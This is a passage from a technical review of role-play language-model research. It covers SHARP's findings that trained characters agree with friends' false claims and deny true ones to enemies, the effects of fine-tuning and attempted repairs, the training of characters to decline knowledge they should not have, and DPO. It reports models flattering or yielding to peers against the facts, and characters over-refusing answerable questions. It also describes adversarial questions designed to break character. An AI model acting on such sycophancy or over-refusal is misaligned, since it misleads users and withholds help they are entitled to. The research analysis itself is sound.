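| ChatGLM2 → ChatHaruhi (English) | 24.95 → 53.43 | 18.64 → 18.70 | 4.93 → 19.12 |
| LLaMA → CharacterLLM (English) | 94.59 → 40.50 | 18.64 → 67.20 | 16.26 → 13.28 |
| LLaMA 2 → Neeko (English) | 83.78 → 11.85 | 7.20 → 76.57 | 23.92 → 21.66 |
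| LLaMA 2 → Pygmalion (English) | 83.78 → 75.88 | 7.20 → 59.87 | 23.92 → 12.78 |

After training, ER rises in three rows, all in the ChatGLM family, and falls in three, all in the LLaMA family, whose base models made more errors. The paper's text, however, describes a general rise in error rates, with Pygmalion as the exception.

From LLaMA to CharacterLLM, SR fell by 54 points and AR rose by 49. The fall in SR makes LLaMA look more sycophantic than it was, because SR also counts neutral replies. LLaMA agreed with only 32% of the false claims and was neutral on another 62%, so even if CharacterLLM never agreed with a false claim, at least 22 of the 54 points would have to come from fewer neutral replies. The rise in AR is stronger evidence that training made the model contrarian. LLaMA rejected none of the true claims and was neutral on 19%, whereas CharacterLLM failed to support two thirds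 of them.

Neutral replies also account for Pygmalion's low error rate, which Kong and colleagues credit to the involvement of users in its training data. Based on its SR and AR, Pygmalion failed to answer correctly about 68% of the time, but only 13% of its replies took the wrong side and the other 55% were neutral. In a typical neutral reply, its Harry says only that he has never seen a square egg.

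Some of the published ARs are probably too low. The table above gives ChatHaruhi an English AR of 18.70%, but the paper's appendix gives 37.75%. Dividing the failures by all 953 claims, instead of by the 472 true ones, would produce the lower figure. The same error would explain ChatHaruhi's Chinese row, which is impossible as printed because its ER is higher than both its SR and its AR, and ER counts only some of the failures that those two count. With the error corrected, the Chinese AR would be about 43%, slightly above the base model's 41%. AR would then rise after training in at least five of the six rows, and in all six if CharacterGLM's figure has the same error. The most consistent change after role-play training would be that models dispute or dodge true claims more often.

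The table also does not isolate the effect of training. Kong and colleagues had the base models answer each claim once, as an assistant talking to a user, while the trained models answered as Harry or another protagonist talking to named friends and enemies. Part of any difference may therefore come from playing a role rather than from training.

A prompt alone can change how often a model agrees. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and had a user state opinions and invite agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more often. Yet in nine models, the average persona agreed less than the same model with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score, for example, fell from 0.36 to 0.05. The test used opinions in two-speaker exchanges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to facts. But the changes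 required no training and are as large as some in the table above.

### Training the same base model in different ways

The published models also differ in their training data and methods. To remove those differences, Kong and colleagues trained 15 models from Qwen1.5, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, in sizes of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training was one pass through English dialogue from Harry Potter, with about 14,000 examples across all characters. They then tested the models as Hermione.

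Some of the 15 received full SFT, which changes all the weights, others received LoRA, and the rest received MoELoRA, a LoRA variant that trains several sets of added matrices and mixes them. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter version, with a single model trained on all the characters. The last two rows follow from the published rates.

| Percent, English claims | Before training | LoRA | Full SFT |
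|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 19.33 | 14.18 | 30.98 |
| AR | 17.37 | 38.18 | 53.94 |
| ER | 6.30 | 15.61 | 10.81 |
| CRF | – | 12.34 | −3.27 |
| All correct replies | 81.6 | 73.9 | 57.6 |
| All neutral replies | 12.1 | 10.5 | 31.5 |

Both LoRA and full SFT reduced the base model's accuracy, but in different ways. The LoRA model took the wrong side more than twice as often as the base model and gave neutral replies about as often. The full SFT model made fewer plain errors than the LoRA model but gave nearly three times as many neutral replies as the base model. Full SFT therefore had the better ER, although LoRA produced more correct answers.

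Their CRFs show the same pattern. The LoRA model's errors depended on Hermione's relationships, while full SFT made her doubtful or contrary with friends and enemies alike. Both models were playing Hermione, so having a role cannot explain the difference. The learning rate might explain it, since LoRA's was ten times higher. Kong and colleagues report that the higher rate made full SFT unstable.

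All 15 trained models in the experiment had a higher AR and ER than the base model of the same size. SR rose in ten and fell in five. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of published models, because the starting model and the source of the dialogue stay the same. But both comparisons are weakened by the fact that only the trained models were playing a character.

Kong and colleagues conclude that as trained models get larger, SR and CRF keep rising while AR and ER fall. Their appendix supports only part of this. Under LoRA, SR falls from 37.13% at 4 billion parameters to 14.18% at 7 billion, then returns to 36.96% at 14 billion. SR also dips at 7 billion under MoELoRA, and rises steadily only under full SFT, from 27.44% to 49.06%. CRF peaks at the middle size under both LoRA and MoELoRA. ER does fall with size under all three methods, reaching 5% to 7% in the largest models, compared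 with 3.88% for the largest base model. Each setting had only one training run, so the dip at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance.

The experiment also compared one model for all characters with a separate model for each. At 7 billion parameters, a full-SFT model trained only on Hermione failed to support 76.06% of true claims, against 53.94% for the shared model, and its ER was 21.80%, twice the shared model's. This is probably because one character supplies too little data, as Kong and colleagues say. They still argue that separate models help full SFT keep relationships distinct. However, the separate models' CRF is only about one point higher at the two smaller sizes, and the shared model's is slightly higher at the largest. Under LoRA, the shared model has the higher CRF at every size. For truthfulness, these results give developers no good reason to train a separate full-SFT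 model for each character.

### Attempts at repair

Kong and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the errors without further training. First, they used retrieval to add relevant material to the prompt. They report that this reduced sycophancy but made characters more adversarial, and the results in their appendix mostly support this. In 12 comparisons of the same trained model with and without retrieval, SR fell in eight, while AR and ER each rose in nine. Retrieval reduces factual errors in other settings, where the retrieved text usually contains the facts in question. Information about Hermione's life would help a model sound like Hermione, but it wouldn't include the fact that eggs aren't square.

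For the second repair, Kong and colleagues instructed ChatHaruhi to rely on facts and logic, avoid flattery and confrontation, and treat all characters equally. SR rose from 53.43% to 59.41%, while AR and ER barely changed. They conclude that a prompt cannot override a learned style, although they note that the instruction differed from the prompts ChatHaruhi had trained on. One instruction tested on one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a general limit on prompting.

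The third repair, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers compare that activity on pairs of contrasting answers, take the average difference, and add or subtract it during later replies. Kong and colleagues steered the Qwen models with one method based on pairs of sycophantic and independent answers and another based on pairs of factual and false answers.

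Steering away from sycophancy made the characters agree with fewer false claims, but it also made them reject more true ones, so ER went up. In one example, Hermione had agreed with Dumbledore that salt is a mineral. After steering she denied it, although she went on to describe its chemistry correctly.

Steering towards facts worked better on ER, which fell, but SR and AR both rose because the characters switched to neutral replies. For example, Hermione had agreed with Dumbledore that eggs are square, but after steering she said she had never seen a square egg. She also stopped correcting Snape on the same point and told him she didn't know what he was talking about.

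Kong and colleagues treat the move to neutrality as a failure because they think a neutral reply still reflects the characters' relationship. That seems too harsh if the aim is to reduce hallucination. "I've never seen one" is a poor answer about eggs, but it isn't false. Factual steering did reduce false statements, though it also made Hermione vaguer and less useful.

### Does style hide knowledge?

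In the published version of the paper, Kong and colleagues describe the errors as a basic limitation of popular post-training methods, which tend to "obscure knowledge beneath style". They claim that the model retains the facts after training, but the character's learned style keeps it from using them.

Their own examples support the first part. CharacterLLM's Harry agrees with Dumbledore that all eggs are square but tells Snape that they are round. Neeko's Harry agrees with Hermione that humans have never used fire, but tells Malfoy that people have used it for thousands of years to cook, heat and light their homes. A habit of contradicting Malfoy could explain the disagreement, but not those details. Sometimes one reply contains both the denial and the fact. In a Chinese reply, ChatHaruhi's Harry rejects Malfoy's claim that seawater is salty, then says that it tastes salty but this isn't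 the whole story.

Such replies suggest how the error may arise. The model writes from left to right, and the training dialogue makes it easy to predict that a reply to Malfoy will open with disagreement, so the rest of the reply has to fit that opening. This would explain why the characters are wrong in opposite directions with friends and enemies, which a general change in tone would not. "Style" is therefore a loose name for what the model has learned, because a habit of opposing one particular person might lead a character to deny that the sea is salty, while short sentences and period slang would not.

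Studies outside SHARP also find that fine-tuning can change a model's answers more than its knowledge. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 short questions and answers. Their scores fell by 35 points on average on tests that required written answers, but stayed within three points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored here by how probable the model found each option. Many of the written answers failed because the training had changed their form. On one test, the share from which the scoring software couldn't extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. The study didn't involve characters, but it shows how a test of replies can exaggerate a loss of knowledge.

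*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tracks internal signals of whether a model treats a statement as true while it plays historical figures. Prompting and persona fine-tuning changed what the model said without much changing those signals. Deeper character training began to shift the signals too, most clearly in the larger model. The idea that a model retains knowledge it doesn't express in character may therefore describe light role-play training well, but heavier training less well.

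The evidence that knowledge is lost comes mainly from training on new facts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models fine-tuned on facts about new individuals got worse at recalling what they had learned in pretraining within the first few hundred training steps. Mixing some of the old material into the training data only partly prevented this. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeats Gekhman and colleagues' set-up and treats the resulting errors as forgetting. Role-play dialogue contains many new facts about fictional people, so some real loss is possible.

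*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), which Kong and colleagues cite, offers an explanation that falls between the two. A model can answer a question from memory or take a shortcut that produces something plausible, and training that rewards the shortcut can keep the model from using its memory. Agreeing with Ron because of who he is would be such a shortcut. Consistent with this explanation, fine-tuning on well-known facts beat fine-tuning on obscure ones by 7% on MMLU and by 4% to 6% on two other sets of questions.

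Kong and colleagues tested whether the models retained general knowledge, using 100 claims about the real world that don't belong in the two Chinese stories. The share handled correctly fell from 72% to 51% in one comparison and from 76% to 54% in another. They interpret this as a decline in general knowledge, but this test also relies on what the characters say, so it can't show whether the models lost the knowledge or just didn't express it in character. The appendix also pairs CharacterGLM and ChatHaruhi with each other's base models, so it is unclear whether the figures compare each model with its own starting point.

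Some of the decline could also be good role-play. An innkeeper in imperial China shouldn't know about gravity. In one example, the innkeeper agrees with one companion that gravity doesn't exist, then explains to another that it is the Earth's pull on objects. The first answer counts as lost knowledge even though it suits the character. The second breaks character and shows that the model still has the knowledge.

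A better test would give the trained model the same claims twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, and also measure the probability it assigns to the true and false versions. If the errors disappeared outside the role, the model would still have the knowledge. Until someone runs this test, the examples suggest that simple common-sense knowledge is more likely hidden than lost, though some may be lost.

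### Loyalty as good acting

Kong and colleagues don't regard all of these errors as faults. In a game where the player has to win over other characters, a Harry who treats Ron and Malfoy alike would be a failure. They propose using the difference between SR and AR to calculate each character's affection automatically. They also acknowledge that people with different personalities show affection differently. A proud character who teases the person she loves would get a low CRF even if the model played her faithfully.

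Strong role-play doesn't have to come with more hallucination. Models with higher role-play scores in Wu and colleagues' tests tended to be less reliable, but OpenAI's o3 did very well on both measures in the English half of the benchmark.

The claims in SHARP make the defence weaker still. Loyalty might lead Silas to praise Agnes's cooking or back up her story about the letter, but not to agree that snow is black. Friends in novels often correct each other, and few do so more than Hermione, yet the trained Hermione tells Dumbledore that eggs are square. In the clearest case, from a set of claims about the wizarding world, Harry agrees with his friends that people can fly on broomsticks, then tells Snape that it is impossible. The reply fits their relationship but not the rest of Harry's character, since he is a gifted flyer and Snape has watched him fly.

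Whether a loyal friend goes along with a false claim also depends on what is at stake. A fairer test would include both claims that a friend might let pass, such as a boast or a white lie, and claims that no friend would accept, to see whether the model treats them differently. SHARP contains almost none of the first kind, so its scores cannot show whether a model has learned when a loyal friend would accept a falsehood.

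### Newer models and other training methods

The models in SHARP date from 2023 and early 2024, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. No one appears to have repeated the test on newer models. More recent studies in which models don't play characters show that models still respond to who is speaking. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models sometimes gave up a correct answer when all their peers gave the same wrong one. How often they did so depended on the peers' credentials and on whether the model had the same standing as they did.

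Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) make the nearest before-and-after comparison in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*. They tested five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in a simulated quiz with several other players. The model first sees earlier rounds, in which each player agreed with it more or less often. It then gets a new question along with the other players' answers. Song and colleagues measured resistance, the share of originally correct answers that the model keeps.

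Agreement in earlier rounds had much the same effect as friendship in SHARP. When the other players chose the most tempting wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 67.5% of its correct answers if those players had always disagreed with it before, and 54.0% if they had always agreed. Its confidence hardly changed. In this test the model had no character profile and no novel to imitate, so the influence of relationships on factual answers doesn't come only from role-play training.

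SFT made the models easier to sway, even though the training examples contained the correct answers. On average, resistance fell by about 16 points, while the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by about 7 points. The largest gains came in easy cases, where the other players were right. When the other players gave tempting wrong answers, performance sometimes fell below the original model's. The models apparently learned to follow the other players more than to check their answers.

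The paper's abstract refers to post-training methods in general, but every role-play model that Kong and colleagues tested was trained with SFT, with or without LoRA. They did not test DPO or RL, either of which could directly penalise falsehoods told out of loyalty. Song and colleagues found that RL with a reward for correct answers restored resistance to within one point of the original models, so the loss under SFT may not extend to other kinds of post-training.

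## Training characters to decline what they should not know

In Kong and colleagues' test, characters failed by denying things that everyone knows. A model playing a medieval monk makes the opposite mistake if it correctly debugs a computer program. The model has the answer stored in its weights and must keep it out of the monk's reply. Dialogue from novels gives a model little practice at this, because nobody in a period novel asks the village doctor about antibiotics. Some researchers have therefore written training scenes in which someone asks a character about things the character should not know.

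### Protective scenes

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this training. The CharacterLLM model that Kong and colleagues tested is based on their method. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They gave GPT-3.5 a profile of each character, usually a Wikipedia page, and used it to list scenes that had probably happened. GPT-3.5 then wrote each scene as a script, with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. Each character had about 1,600 scenes, averaging 13 turns.

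Shao and colleagues also included fewer than 100 *protective scenes* per character, in which someone keeps asking about something the character could not know, and the character reacts with ignorance and confusion. For example, a traveller might press Dr Reeve about penicillin, and Reeve would ask what sort of remedy that was.

The researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes a puzzled reply more likely after a certain kind of question but is not designed to remove the fact from the weights. They describe this as teaching the model to forget, but elsewhere they say that the models pretend not to know, which is a better description.

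The separate copies address a different risk, that one character will pick up another's memories during training. Beethoven's copy, for example, never trains on Newton's scenes. But all nine copies start with the same knowledge from pretraining, and the protective scenes are the only part of the method meant to address it.

Shao and colleagues tested the models with 857 single questions and with longer interviews conducted by ChatGPT, which followed up when a character evaded a question. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including avoiding knowledge the character would not have. The trained characters scored higher on that quality than Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants also built on LLaMA 7B.

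This comparison tests the whole training method, so it provides little evidence about the protective scenes. Shao and colleagues support those with an example in which an interviewer asks Beethoven for a sorting program in Python. The copy trained without protective scenes answers the request, while the copy trained with them says it doesn't understand. They also report that the scenes did not interfere with the rest of the portrayal, but they give no scores with and without the scenes. GPT-3.5 both wrote the training scenes and judged the replies, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own writing.

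Other developers have used similar examples. *From LLM to Conversational Agent* (2024) describes scenes that teach a sales assistant the limits of its job, so that it doesn't write code or give out recipes. The role-play dataset *RoleMRC* (2025) includes scripted refusals in which the character says a question is "beyond my knowledge and skills". In *ERABAL* (2024), the user says something false about the character, who has to notice the error and respond in character.

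### Questions unlike the training scenes

In *RoleBreak*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such training holds up against questions designed to defeat it. They wrote 1,013 questions for 50 characters and hid the characters' names, because some models might have seen the better-known characters in training. In each conversation, one user questioned one character.

They attribute the failures to two causes. First, training covers only a tiny share of the questions people might ask. A model playing Beethoven had learned to decline programming questions, but it still explained a topic in geology, and it wrote the program when asked in Chinese. Second, a question can conflict with the role, for example by assuming something that never happened to the character. The model then has to follow both the profile and the user. Some users create this conflict on purpose to take the story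 somewhere new.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that break character, and question fidelity measures whether the reply fits the question. GPT-4 scored story coherence out of 5.

| Llama 3 8B | Hallucination rate | Question fidelity | Story coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.59 | 0.77 | 3.45 |
| Character-LLM training without protective scenes | 0.57 | 0.79 | 3.61 |
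| Protective training | 0.54 | 0.75 | 3.19 |
| DITTO | 0.44 | 0.73 | 3.22 |
| RoleFact | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.14 |
| Narrator Mode | 0.41 | 0.79 | 3.78 |

The first three rows provide the comparison missing from *Character-LLM*. Protective training lowered the hallucination rate by five points compared with the untrained model, but by only three compared with the model given role-play training alone. With about 1,000 questions, a three-point difference could easily be chance. Story coherence fell from 3.61 to 3.19.

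DITTO, another training method, did much better. It trains characters to decline questions meant for other characters. But the test may have favored DITTO, because Tang and colleagues built their questions from a test set made by DITTO's developers. One of their techniques also replaces a character's description with that of a similar character, which produces questions much like those in DITTO's training. If the test did favor DITTO, the result supports their first explanation, that refusal training works best on questions that resemble the training examples.

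Training can achieve larger gains in safety refusals, where a role-play model has to decline risky requests rather than questions beyond its character's knowledge. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) reports that SFT raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the adversarial part of a safety-refusal test from 42.49 to 73.51, and reinforcement learning brought it to only 74.68. The developers also found that training on role-play data significantly harmed the model's general abilities as an agent.

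### Checking facts and adding story

The two lowest hallucination rates in the table came from methods without training. RoleFact, by Sadeq and colleagues, checks a reply after the model drafts it. It splits the draft into single facts and looks for each one in scenes retrieved from the script. If the scenes don't support a fact, the model judges several times whether the fact is true of the story. The fact stays if at least 60% of the judgements support it. Otherwise, the model rewrites the reply without it.

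RoleFact raised the share of supported facts in GPT-3.5's replies from 0.61 to 0.72 on questions meant to mix up fictional worlds. In interviews about particular scenes, references to events that had not yet happened in the story fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. The replies stayed about as informative, with 3.7 supported facts each instead of 3.8. A stricter version that kept only facts found in the retrieved scenes reduced the number of supported facts per reply to 2.8, and people rated its imitation of the characters' speech lower.

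RoleFact's second check tests whether a fact belongs to the story, which is a looser standard than whether the character speaking knows it. The check should remove a mention of Hogwarts from Reeve's conversation, but it could keep a true fact that only Agnes knows.

Tang and colleagues propose Narrator Mode, a method meant to avoid refusals. A model first expands the short profile into a fuller account of the character and the world. For each question, it then writes a short piece of plot around the exchange, such as the setting and the character's mood, to give the character something to respond to. It checks the reply against both texts and tries again if the reply doesn't match.

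In the table, Narrator Mode has nearly the same hallucination rate as RoleFact but much better story coherence. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5. Its hallucination rate fell from 0.48 to 0.37 with RoleFact and 0.36 with Narrator Mode, while its coherence dropped from 4.13 to 3.36 with RoleFact and rose to 4.21 with Narrator Mode. However, Narrator Mode requires several extra steps for every reply, and Tang and colleagues admit that the added story sometimes makes a character depart from his role.

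Their examples raise doubts about the hallucination rates. In one, a user asks a fourteenth-century Chinese emperor about the goals of an African organisation founded in 1963. Under Narrator Mode, the emperor says it was founded long after his reign, then imagines what its leader would have wanted. Tang and colleagues count this as a success, but an emperor who died in 1398 could not know when the organisation began. RoleFact's refusal has the same flaw, because the emperor explains that his reign ended centuries before the founding. In a convincing refusal, he would ask what the organisation was.

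### Recognising a boundary and keeping to it

The emperor's reply shows that a model can recognise that its character would not know something and still answer as if the character did. Han and colleagues found the same with their paired questions in CHARM. In one pair, a model playing Shakespeare must say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the heroine of a modern chess drama, and in a separate run must decline to say who taught her to play. Other pairs concern modern ideas such as smartphones.

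The table shows how often each model declined and how often it answered after missing the boundary. The last two columns show how often it answered despite recognising the boundary, for each type of question.

| Percent | Declined | Missed the boundary and answered | Recognised it and answered: modern ideas | Recognised it and answered: people from other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 8.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
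| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.5 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

GPT-5.5 almost never let a historical character discuss smartphones after denying knowledge of them, but it did worse than GPT-4o on people from other worlds. Testing only for anachronisms would therefore make the problem look nearly solved. The two models differ in many ways besides post-training, so the table cannot show what caused the improvement.

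Better recognition did not reliably lead to more refusals. Qwen3 8B answered only 62.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, the lowest share of any model, yet it declined more often than every other model except Gemini. The recognition figures for people from other worlds are less reliable because they come from only 80 yes-or-no questions, compared with 732 factual ones, so one wrong "yes" can change the label on about nine answers.

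Han and colleagues conclude that models often fail to suppress facts they have stored. To check this, they took the cases in which a model denied knowing a person and then picked the true answer about that person, and they asked the question again with the model playing that person. For example, they asked the model, as Beth Harmon, who had taught her. Gemini answered correctly in all 388 of its cases and GPT-5.5 in 510 of 519, which guessing could hardly explain.

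For GPT-4o, stored facts explain much less. It recognised the boundary in 588 cases but chose the true fact in only 60 of them. It declined just 76 of all 732 questions about people from other worlds, so it must have chosen a false answer in at least 452 of the 588 cases. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the model to pick the answer the character would most likely give. For example, a Shakespeare who has never heard of Beth Harmon might well guess that a chess club taught her. Training the model to hold back true facts would not prevent such guesses. The model would also have to learn that a character can say he doesn't know.

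The two kinds of failure therefore call for different training data. A model that fails to detect when a question falls outside the character's knowledge needs data showing what belongs to the character's time and story, such as fuller profiles or examples about dates. If the model detects this but answers anyway, it needs practice in declining, or a penalty for answering. Protective scenes offer that practice, although the *RoleBreak* results suggest that training on a few dozen scenes about a few topics does not generalise far. Han and colleagues propose fine-tuning and penalties for out-of-bounds facts but did not test either.

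Han and colleagues did find a large effect without training. When GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no question first and the factual question later in the same conversation, it declined 80.6% of the questions about people from other worlds, up from 10.4%. They warn that the model may simply have kept to its earlier "no". That might be good enough for a game, where a character should stick to his own denial. But every correct answer in this test was a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still answer questions within the character's knowledge.

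### Denied knowledge that still shapes a choice

Even if training makes a character reliably deny knowing what he should not know, that knowledge may still affect his other behaviour. Silas could say he has never heard of penicillin and yet accept it more readily than a powder with an invented name.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, measured this effect in simulated survey respondents. They paired each of a set of obscure real items, such as food additives, skincare ingredients and companies, with an invented twin that had a similar name. Psyllium husk, for example, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate twins because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise them. In the final set of 178 pairs, the facts on record about the real item were favourable in 88 and unfavourable in 90.

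The respondents were personas whose profiles gave them little knowledge of the subject. In the main condition, the prompt also stated that the persona had never heard of the item. Five models from the Gemini and GPT-5.6 families rated the real items and their twins on seven-point scales.

Two of the models each answered 96 questions about 24 real items, and their personas never claimed to know any of them. In the ratings, however, favourable real items scored an average of 0.324 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap appeared in all five models and for 72 of the 88 items.

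For unfavourable items the average gap was close to zero, but this concealed two opposite effects. Lee and colleagues separate them with

F = (P + U) / 2 and S = (P − U) / 2,

where P is the average gap between real item and twin for favourable items, and U is the same for unfavourable ones. F is the part that raises or lowers all real items alike, as mere familiarity with a name might. S is the part that follows what is known about the item. If familiarity and knowledge act equally strongly on both groups of items, the two numbers measure the two effects.

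For household chemicals, rated on safety, P was 0.285 and U was −0.565, giving F = −0.14 and S = 0.425, so the ratings mostly followed the real hazards. For companies, rated on whether the persona would buy from them, P was 0.505 and U was 0.631, giving F = 0.568 and S = −0.063, so real companies scored higher than invented ones regardless of their record. Lee and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and either the subject or the wording of the question could be the cause, because both changed together.

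The gap also may not come entirely from knowledge the persona should lack. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still rate it above its twin, because "husk" is an ordinary English word that suggests a plant, while "humb" suggests nothing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and had no human respondents for comparison. The gap is modest compared with that of expert personas, who were allowed to use their knowledge and rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

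None of the models was specially trained to play ignorant characters, so the study cannot show what such training would do. It does show that testing refusals alone is not enough. Protective scenes teach a character to deny knowledge, which these personas already did perfectly. A test of training should also include decisions, such as what a character buys or whom he trusts, with an invented item for comparison.

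### When a character declines too much

A character also fails if he declines questions he should be able to answer. Reeve, a physician, should be puzzled by penicillin but not by cholera. A test in which every right answer is a refusal cannot detect this failure, because a model can do well on it by learning to refuse everything.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built a test with both kinds of question. It has 2,442 questions that a character from one of eight novels could answer and 1,944 that the character could not. Each offers four answers and a refusal. A character who declined everything would get 44% of them right. That is more than any of the six existing methods in the comparison, none of which would exceed about 41%. To prevent this, the score is a weighted harmonic mean,

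score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ / a₁ + n₂ / a₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares the model gets right. The score is zero if either share is zero.

The best system in the test gives each character a memory of only the scenes and facts available to that character, without training the model. It answered 68.1% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 81.2% of the unanswerable ones, for a score of 73.3%. When the researchers removed the facts and kept only the scenes, it declined 93.1% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 10.8% of the answerable ones, and its score fell to 17.8%. A simple version of retrieval from the whole book answered 63.8% of the answerable questions but declined only 10.0% of the unanswerable ones.

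Those results come from changing what the model can read, but refusal training carries the same risk. In *RoleBreak*, all three refusal-based methods in the table scored below untrained Llama on question fidelity and story coherence. Tang and colleagues point out that users of role-play systems often want the story to move on, and a refusal stops it. Over-refusal might help explain why CharacterLLM failed to support two thirds of the true common-sense claims in Kong and colleagues' test. A model trained to act confused by strange questions could easily act confused by the claim that fish live in water. Kong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and training on dialogue alone had a similar effect on other models.

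The order of training can affect how much ability a model loses when it learns to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which doesn't involve characters, describes models trained to decline both unsafe requests and questions they could not answer. Training on unsafe requests first substantially reduced the models' general ability and the number of correct answers they gave. The reverse order preserved both and still taught the models to decline.

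Some researchers now penalise characters both for answering beyond their knowledge and for refusing questions within it. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) mixes requests that conflict with a role's knowledge with requests that don't. The scoring instructions in *MOA* (2025), a training method for role-play models, give zero for either mistake. Protective scenes could be balanced in the same way: for each scene in which Reeve is baffled by penicillin, another could have him speak confidently about leeches or laudanum.

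### From an interview to a group

None of these studies tested a trained character's knowledge boundary in a conversation with three or more speakers. *Character-LLM* comes closest in its training data, where Beethoven's scenes include his family and teachers, but its tests have a single interviewer. *RoleBreak* has one user and one character. CHARM and *Staying In Character* measure boundaries with multiple-choice questions, and Lee and colleagues use ratings. *Staying In Character* also compares stories with several characters, but it compares their narrative quality rather than the characters' knowledge boundaries.

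The basic problem carries over to multi-role dialogue, because the model has the same knowledge in its weights however many characters are in the dialogue. The gap between recognition and behaviour appears to carry over too. In Zhang's scenes, most models correctly stated what a character could perceive but still used information the character could not perceive.

In a group scene, what a character should decline also changes as he learns from the others. Suppose a time traveller joins the party at the inn and explains penicillin. Reeve can now repeat the word and ask about it, although he still could not describe how to make it. A model that has learned to treat penicillin as a forbidden topic would have him claim he had never heard of it. To avoid this, the training scenes would have to include characters who learn something from the others and then use only what they were told.

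A model that plays the whole cast must also answer the same question differently for different characters. The traveller should explain penicillin and Reeve should be baffled by it, so the model must tie the refusal to the character rather than the topic. Using a separate model for each character, as *Character-LLM* does, avoids this problem but requires a new round of training for every character. Developers could instead train a shared model on two characters' replies to the same question. DITTO's swapped questions already come close to this, and DITTO had the lowest hallucination rate of the trained models in *RoleBreak*. Developers could also build preference pairs in which the refusal is the preferred reply and the rejected reply uses knowledge the character should not have.

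## Preference optimisation for characters

Unlike supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model bad replies to learn to avoid. Developers usually apply it after SFT. The role-play studies that use it mostly aim to improve acting in general, with accuracy as one part of that.

### From two replies to a loss

In the pair from the inn, Reeve asks where the letter went in the preferred reply and tells the others to look under the flour bin in the rejected one.

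DPO needs the probability of each reply under two models: the model in training and a frozen copy of it from before the training, called the reference model. These probabilities are tiny, so the software works with their logarithms. A log-probability of −40, for example, is a probability of about four in a billion billion. Subtracting the reference model's figure from the trained model's gives the change in each reply since training began:

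change = log π(reply | prompt) − log π_ref(reply | prompt),

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (change in preferred reply − change in rejected reply)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how wide the gap must grow before the loss flattens out. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model writes no new replies during training, and the developer doesn't need a separate model to score them.

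Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both replies a log-probability of −40. The model being trained starts out identical to the reference, so both changes are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the preferred reply has a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one has −60. The changes are now −2 and −20, a gap of 18. Multiplying the gap by β gives 1.8, σ(1.8) is about 0.858, and the loss is down to about 0.153.

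Training is going well by this measure, but the preferred reply is now only about a seventh as likely as before. This can happen because the two replies share names, phrases and tone, so a change to the weights that makes one less likely often makes the other less likely too. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, and the loss has no term for those. Reeve might now ask some other sensible question, or he might repeat the leak in different words by suggesting that somebody move the flour.

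### Keeping the good reply likely

*ACTOR* trains models to predict what a character in a novel does next. For DPO, the preferred reply is what the character did in the book, and the rejected one is an invented action that suits the situation but not the character. The paper warns that DPO might teach a model to pick the right action from a list without making it more likely to write that action unprompted.

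The remedy, which comes from earlier work, is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred reply:

total loss = DPO loss + α × (average of −log p over the preferred reply's tokens).

If the preferred reply in the example has 20 tokens, this average rises from 2.0 to 2.1 as the reply becomes less likely. With α at 1, the total still falls, from 2.693 to 2.253. The added term penalises the drop in likelihood but doesn't rule it out. It should matter more later, because the DPO term flattens as the gap widens.

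After this training, three models' accuracy at choosing the character's real action from four options rose by about nine percentage points. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, went from 76.96% to 86.00%. On 28 books left out of training, the gains were still seven to nine points. SFT on dialogue from novels seems to have had the opposite effect. CoSER 8B scored 57.41% on the same test, compared with 69.15% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was trained from. *ACTOR* cautions that CoSER's training had a different aim.

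Some of the nine points may come from the models spotting machine-written options, because the wrong answers in the test come from the same process as the rejected replies in training. But accuracy fell when the prompt lacked the character's profile or recent memories, so the models were also using information about the character.

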